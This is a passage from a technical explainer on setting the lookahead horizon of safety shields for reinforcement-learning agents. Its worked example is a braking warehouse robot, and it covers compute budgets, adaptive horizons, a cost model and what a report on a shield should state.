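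Measurements from training are not enough to choose a horizon if the simulator waits for the shield. Removing the shield after training doesn't avoid the problem either. Könighofer and colleagues trained a Snake agent with a reward for cutting off its opponent. When they trained it with a shield that didn't penalise blocked actions, it won 906 of 1,000 games with a shield in place, but only 698 without one. It had never experienced the consequences of the actions that the shield blocked. An agent trained without a shield won 870 games without one.

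Prediction errors can limit the horizon more than computing time does. If the brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, the robot's position error reaches 10 cm after about 14 braking steps. A designer who has room for a safety margin of only 10 cm therefore needs a better braking model before a horizon of 21 is reliable. Jin and colleagues also note that engineering constraints usually limit how many steps ahead a designer can judge safety.

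### What reasons do published papers give?

Few papers derive their horizon from the environment.

| Work | Horizon | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Könighofer and colleagues | 15 | The general rule about decision states. They support the value 15 with their test results. |
| Thomas and colleagues | 10 | It worked slightly better than 5. |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | 15, plus a critic | Model errors accumulate in longer rollouts. |
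| Jin and colleagues | 0 to 2 steps after the action | They compare path length with computing time. |
| Giacobbe and Kroening | 5 | None, though they plot computing cost and newly satisfied properties for each horizon. |
| Brorholt and colleagues | 100 by default | None, though they test ten horizons. |

The default of 100 used by Brorholt and colleagues is also the length of the roads in their crossroads environment, but they don't connect the two. Trying a few values, as Thomas and colleagues did, is reasonable for tuning an agent's training. It is weaker support for a safety claim, because comparing 5 and 10 steps can't reveal a dead end 12 steps deep.

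### Fitting the robot's search into 10,000 steps

At a horizon of 21, the robot's full search has about 10 billion paths. The shield can manage with far fewer if it considers every first action but then assumes that the robot makes only four more choices and holds each for 0.5 s. This leaves 3⁵ = 243 plans. The number of simulated steps is

3 × 1 + 9 × 5 + 27 × 5 + 81 × 5 + 243 × 5 = 1,803

At 100,000 steps a second, this takes 18 ms. The robot still makes a new choice every 0.1 s, because only the search uses the long holds.

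Each of the 243 plans is also a path in the full search, so the shorter search never approves an action that the full search would reject. This is true only if the shield checks for collisions every 0.1 s during each hold. At full speed the robot covers a metre in 0.5 s, so a shield that checked only the end of each hold could miss a pillar along the way.

In front of a fixed wall, the two searches always agree, because full braking is the safest continuation and is one of the 243 plans. Among moving obstacles, the shorter search may block a safe action. For example, the robot might be driving at 1.8 m/s between two carts moving at 1.7 m/s, one 5 cm ahead and the other 5 cm behind. It could safely hold its speed for one more step, brake for one step to match the carts, and then stay at 1.7 m/s. But the shorter search has no plan with a single braking step after the first action. If the robot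 brakes for 0.5 s, the cart behind hits it, and if it holds 1.8 m/s for that long, it hits the cart in front. The shield therefore blocks holding speed, and the robot has to brake at once.

Holds of different lengths solve this. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes a vehicle controller that plans in short intervals for the near future and longer ones further ahead. With holds of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps after the first action, the robot's shield still looks 21 steps ahead. It has 729 plans and needs 8,085 simulated steps, which also fits the budget. One of these plans is to hold for a step, brake for a step and then match the carts, so the shield allows the robot to hold.

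A plan that fits this pattern may no longer fit it one step later, when every hold starts at a different time. The shield could then approve an action but find no safe plan at the next decision, even though one exists. To prevent this, it should keep the rest of the last approved plan and try adding each of the three actions to the end. This adds at most 23 simulated steps.

### What do fewer actions and longer intervals cost?

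Like holding actions, leaving an action out of the later steps of the search can only make the shield stricter. If the robot's shield searches all three first actions but only braking and holding after that, a horizon of *h* takes 3 × (2^h − 1) simulated steps, so the budget allows a horizon of 11 instead of 8. That is still too short at 2 m/s, but just long enough if the designer also caps the robot's speed at 1 m/s.

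Removing an action from the robot itself is riskier. A robot that can no longer steer has fewer paths to search, but it may lose its only way to avoid a person who steps in front of it.

If the robot actually holds each action for longer, the shield gains time but the robot reacts later. Suppose a person steps into its path just after it has chosen an action. At 2 m/s, a robot that chooses every 0.1 s travels up to 20 cm before it can respond, and one that chooses every 0.5 s travels up to a metre. This delay matters little in an empty warehouse aisle, but it could be unacceptable near people.

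The length of each hold also has to be predictable. Giacobbe and Kroening report that Gym, OpenAI's collection of training environments, repeats each Atari action for 3, 4 or 5 frames at random. Five actions then cover 15 to 25 frames instead of 5, but each action has three possible outcomes. A shield that checks every outcome may have to check 54⁵ paths, or about 459 million, compared with 1.9 million if every action lasts exactly four frames.

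### Should the horizon change with the situation?

A shield can save computing time by looking far ahead only when it needs to. Most research on this idea concerns model predictive control, in which a controller plans over a limited horizon, carries out the first step and plans again. In the simplest version, the controller sets its horizon with a formula based on speed, tracking error or distance to obstacles, as *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* explains. *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2016) shortens the horizon as the system settles. Its proof that the system will settle requires ideal conditions, such as an exact model.

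A program can also learn which horizon to use. Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021) trained one to choose the horizon from the current state in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*. It clearly outperformed a fixed horizon on two control tasks after a few minutes of learning. *Fast Adaptive Regression-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) also accounts for upcoming changes in the path the system must follow. A shield may need this too, because a robot's current speed and position don't indicate a sharp bend ahead.

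Bulitko's *Learning for Adaptive Real-time Search* selects the search depth separately in each state and reports that learning converged 5 to 30 times faster. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) found that adapting the lookahead helped in a maze and in Atari games, but its guarantees require approximate knowledge of the best achievable reward. It leaves open whether an adaptive horizon can always beat the best fixed one.

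These results concern control performance, learning speed and computing time. For a shield, deciding when to extend the search is the hard part. The extension can't wait until a short search finds danger, because the agent may already be in a dead end by then. With a horizon of 8, the robot's shield lets it hold full speed until it is about 1.36 metres from the wall, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop.

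The robot's speed is a better signal, because it determines the stopping time. From speed *v*, the robot can be moving at most 0.1 m/s faster after its next action, so a horizon of

*h* = 1 + (*v* + 0.1) / 0.1

is always enough, up to the maximum of 21. At 0.6 m/s this gives 8, and a full search takes 9,840 simulated steps. The shield can therefore search every path up to 0.6 m/s and switch to held actions above that. It can also skip the search whenever the wall is more than 2.2 metres away, since no single action can then put the robot in a dead end.

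This lowers the average computing time but not the maximum. The robot still needs 21 steps when it approaches the wall at full speed, and the shield must meet its deadline then too. A learned rule may also choose too short a horizon in situations that were rare in its training, so the designer should set a minimum horizon.

### Weighing delay against missed dead ends

If the agent can safely wait for the shield, the designer can treat the horizon as a question of cost. Planning researchers do something similar. *Learning in Real-Time Search* (2011) describes work by Russell and Wefald and by Koenig on choosing the search depth that minimises a weighted sum of planning cost and the cost of carrying out the plan. For a shield, the cost per decision is

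*J*(*h*) = *D*(*h*) + *p*(*h*) × *L*

where *D*(*h*) is the cost of the delay, *p*(*h*) is the probability that the shield lets the agent into a dead end, and *L* is the harm this causes. The best horizon is the one with the lowest *J*. If a longer horizon also makes the shield block profitable actions, as it did for some agents of Brorholt and colleagues, the designer should add the lost reward.

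All the numbers in this example are invented. A warehouse robot makes 100,000 decisions a year and stands still while it waits for each answer. Waiting costs €0.01 a second, and a missed dead end causes €5,000 of damage.

| Horizon | Wait per decision | Delay cost per year | Missed dead ends per year | Damage per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | €100 | 10 | €50,000 | €50,100 |
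| 15 | 0.5 s | €500 | 1 | €5,000 | €5,500 |
| 20 | 2.5 s | €2,500 | 0.1 | €500 | €3,000 |
| 25 | 12.5 s | €12,500 | 0.05 | €250 | €12,750 |

A horizon of 20 is the cheapest of the four. It remains the cheapest for any damage between about €2,200 and €200,000, so the designer needs only a rough estimate of the damage.

The probabilities are a bigger problem. If the shield actually missed one dead end a year at a horizon of 20, its total cost would be €7,500, and a horizon of 15 would be cheaper. The designer would need about 3 million decisions without a miss, or 30 years of work for one robot, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1 a year (one in a million decisions).

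Without such data, it is safer to choose a horizon that covers every dead end the designer can identify and to treat the deadline as a fixed limit. This worst-case rule is also preferable when a violation could injure someone or when the agent can't wait safely. In the last case, a late answer can itself cause an accident, so the formula would have to count that harm too.

### Why doesn't a steady violation rate show that the horizon is long enough?

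Every horizon tested may be too short. In crossroads, for example, the violation rate stayed the same from 6 to 75 steps and fell to zero at 100.

The braking robot shows how this happens. Suppose its policy drives at full speed towards the wall whenever the shield allows it, and each test starts from a random distance well beyond the stopping distance. At a horizon of 14, the shield allows full speed until the robot is within 1.955 metres of the wall, which is too close to stop, so every test ends in a collision. The same happens at every shorter horizon. At a horizon of 15, about one test in ten ends safely, and at 21 all of them do.

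A designer who measures only the collision rate could miss the benefit of a longer horizon. The rate is 100% at horizons of 5, 8, 11 and 14, but the worst impact speed falls from 1.6 m/s at a horizon of 5 to 0.7 m/s at 14.

A rate that stays at zero can be misleading too if the tests never bring the agent near a deep dead end, so the designer should start some tests just before dead ends of known depth. The designer also needs a reason why nothing beyond the horizon matters. For example, the aircraft episodes are limited to 20 steps, and the robot facing a fixed wall has stopped by the end of the search.

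### What should a report on a shield state?

Readers need enough detail to judge whether the horizon suits the system and whether the shield can run fast enough. The table lists the main items, with calculated values for the robot at 2 m/s using the 243-plan search.

| Item | Why it matters | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in steps and seconds | The same number of steps covers less time if the agent acts more often. | 21 steps, 2.1 s |
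| Reason for the horizon | Readers can check whether it still applies to their own system. | stopping time plus the proposed action |
| Longest decision time, deadline and hardware | An average can hide late answers. | 18 ms of 100 ms, at 100,000 simulated steps a second |
| Fallback when every action fails or the answer is late | It determines how bad a missed dead end or a slow search can be. | full braking, or the rest of the last approved plan |
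| Violations and their severity at several horizons | Readers can see what a shorter horizon would cost. | collisions in every full-speed test up to a horizon of 14, none at 21 |
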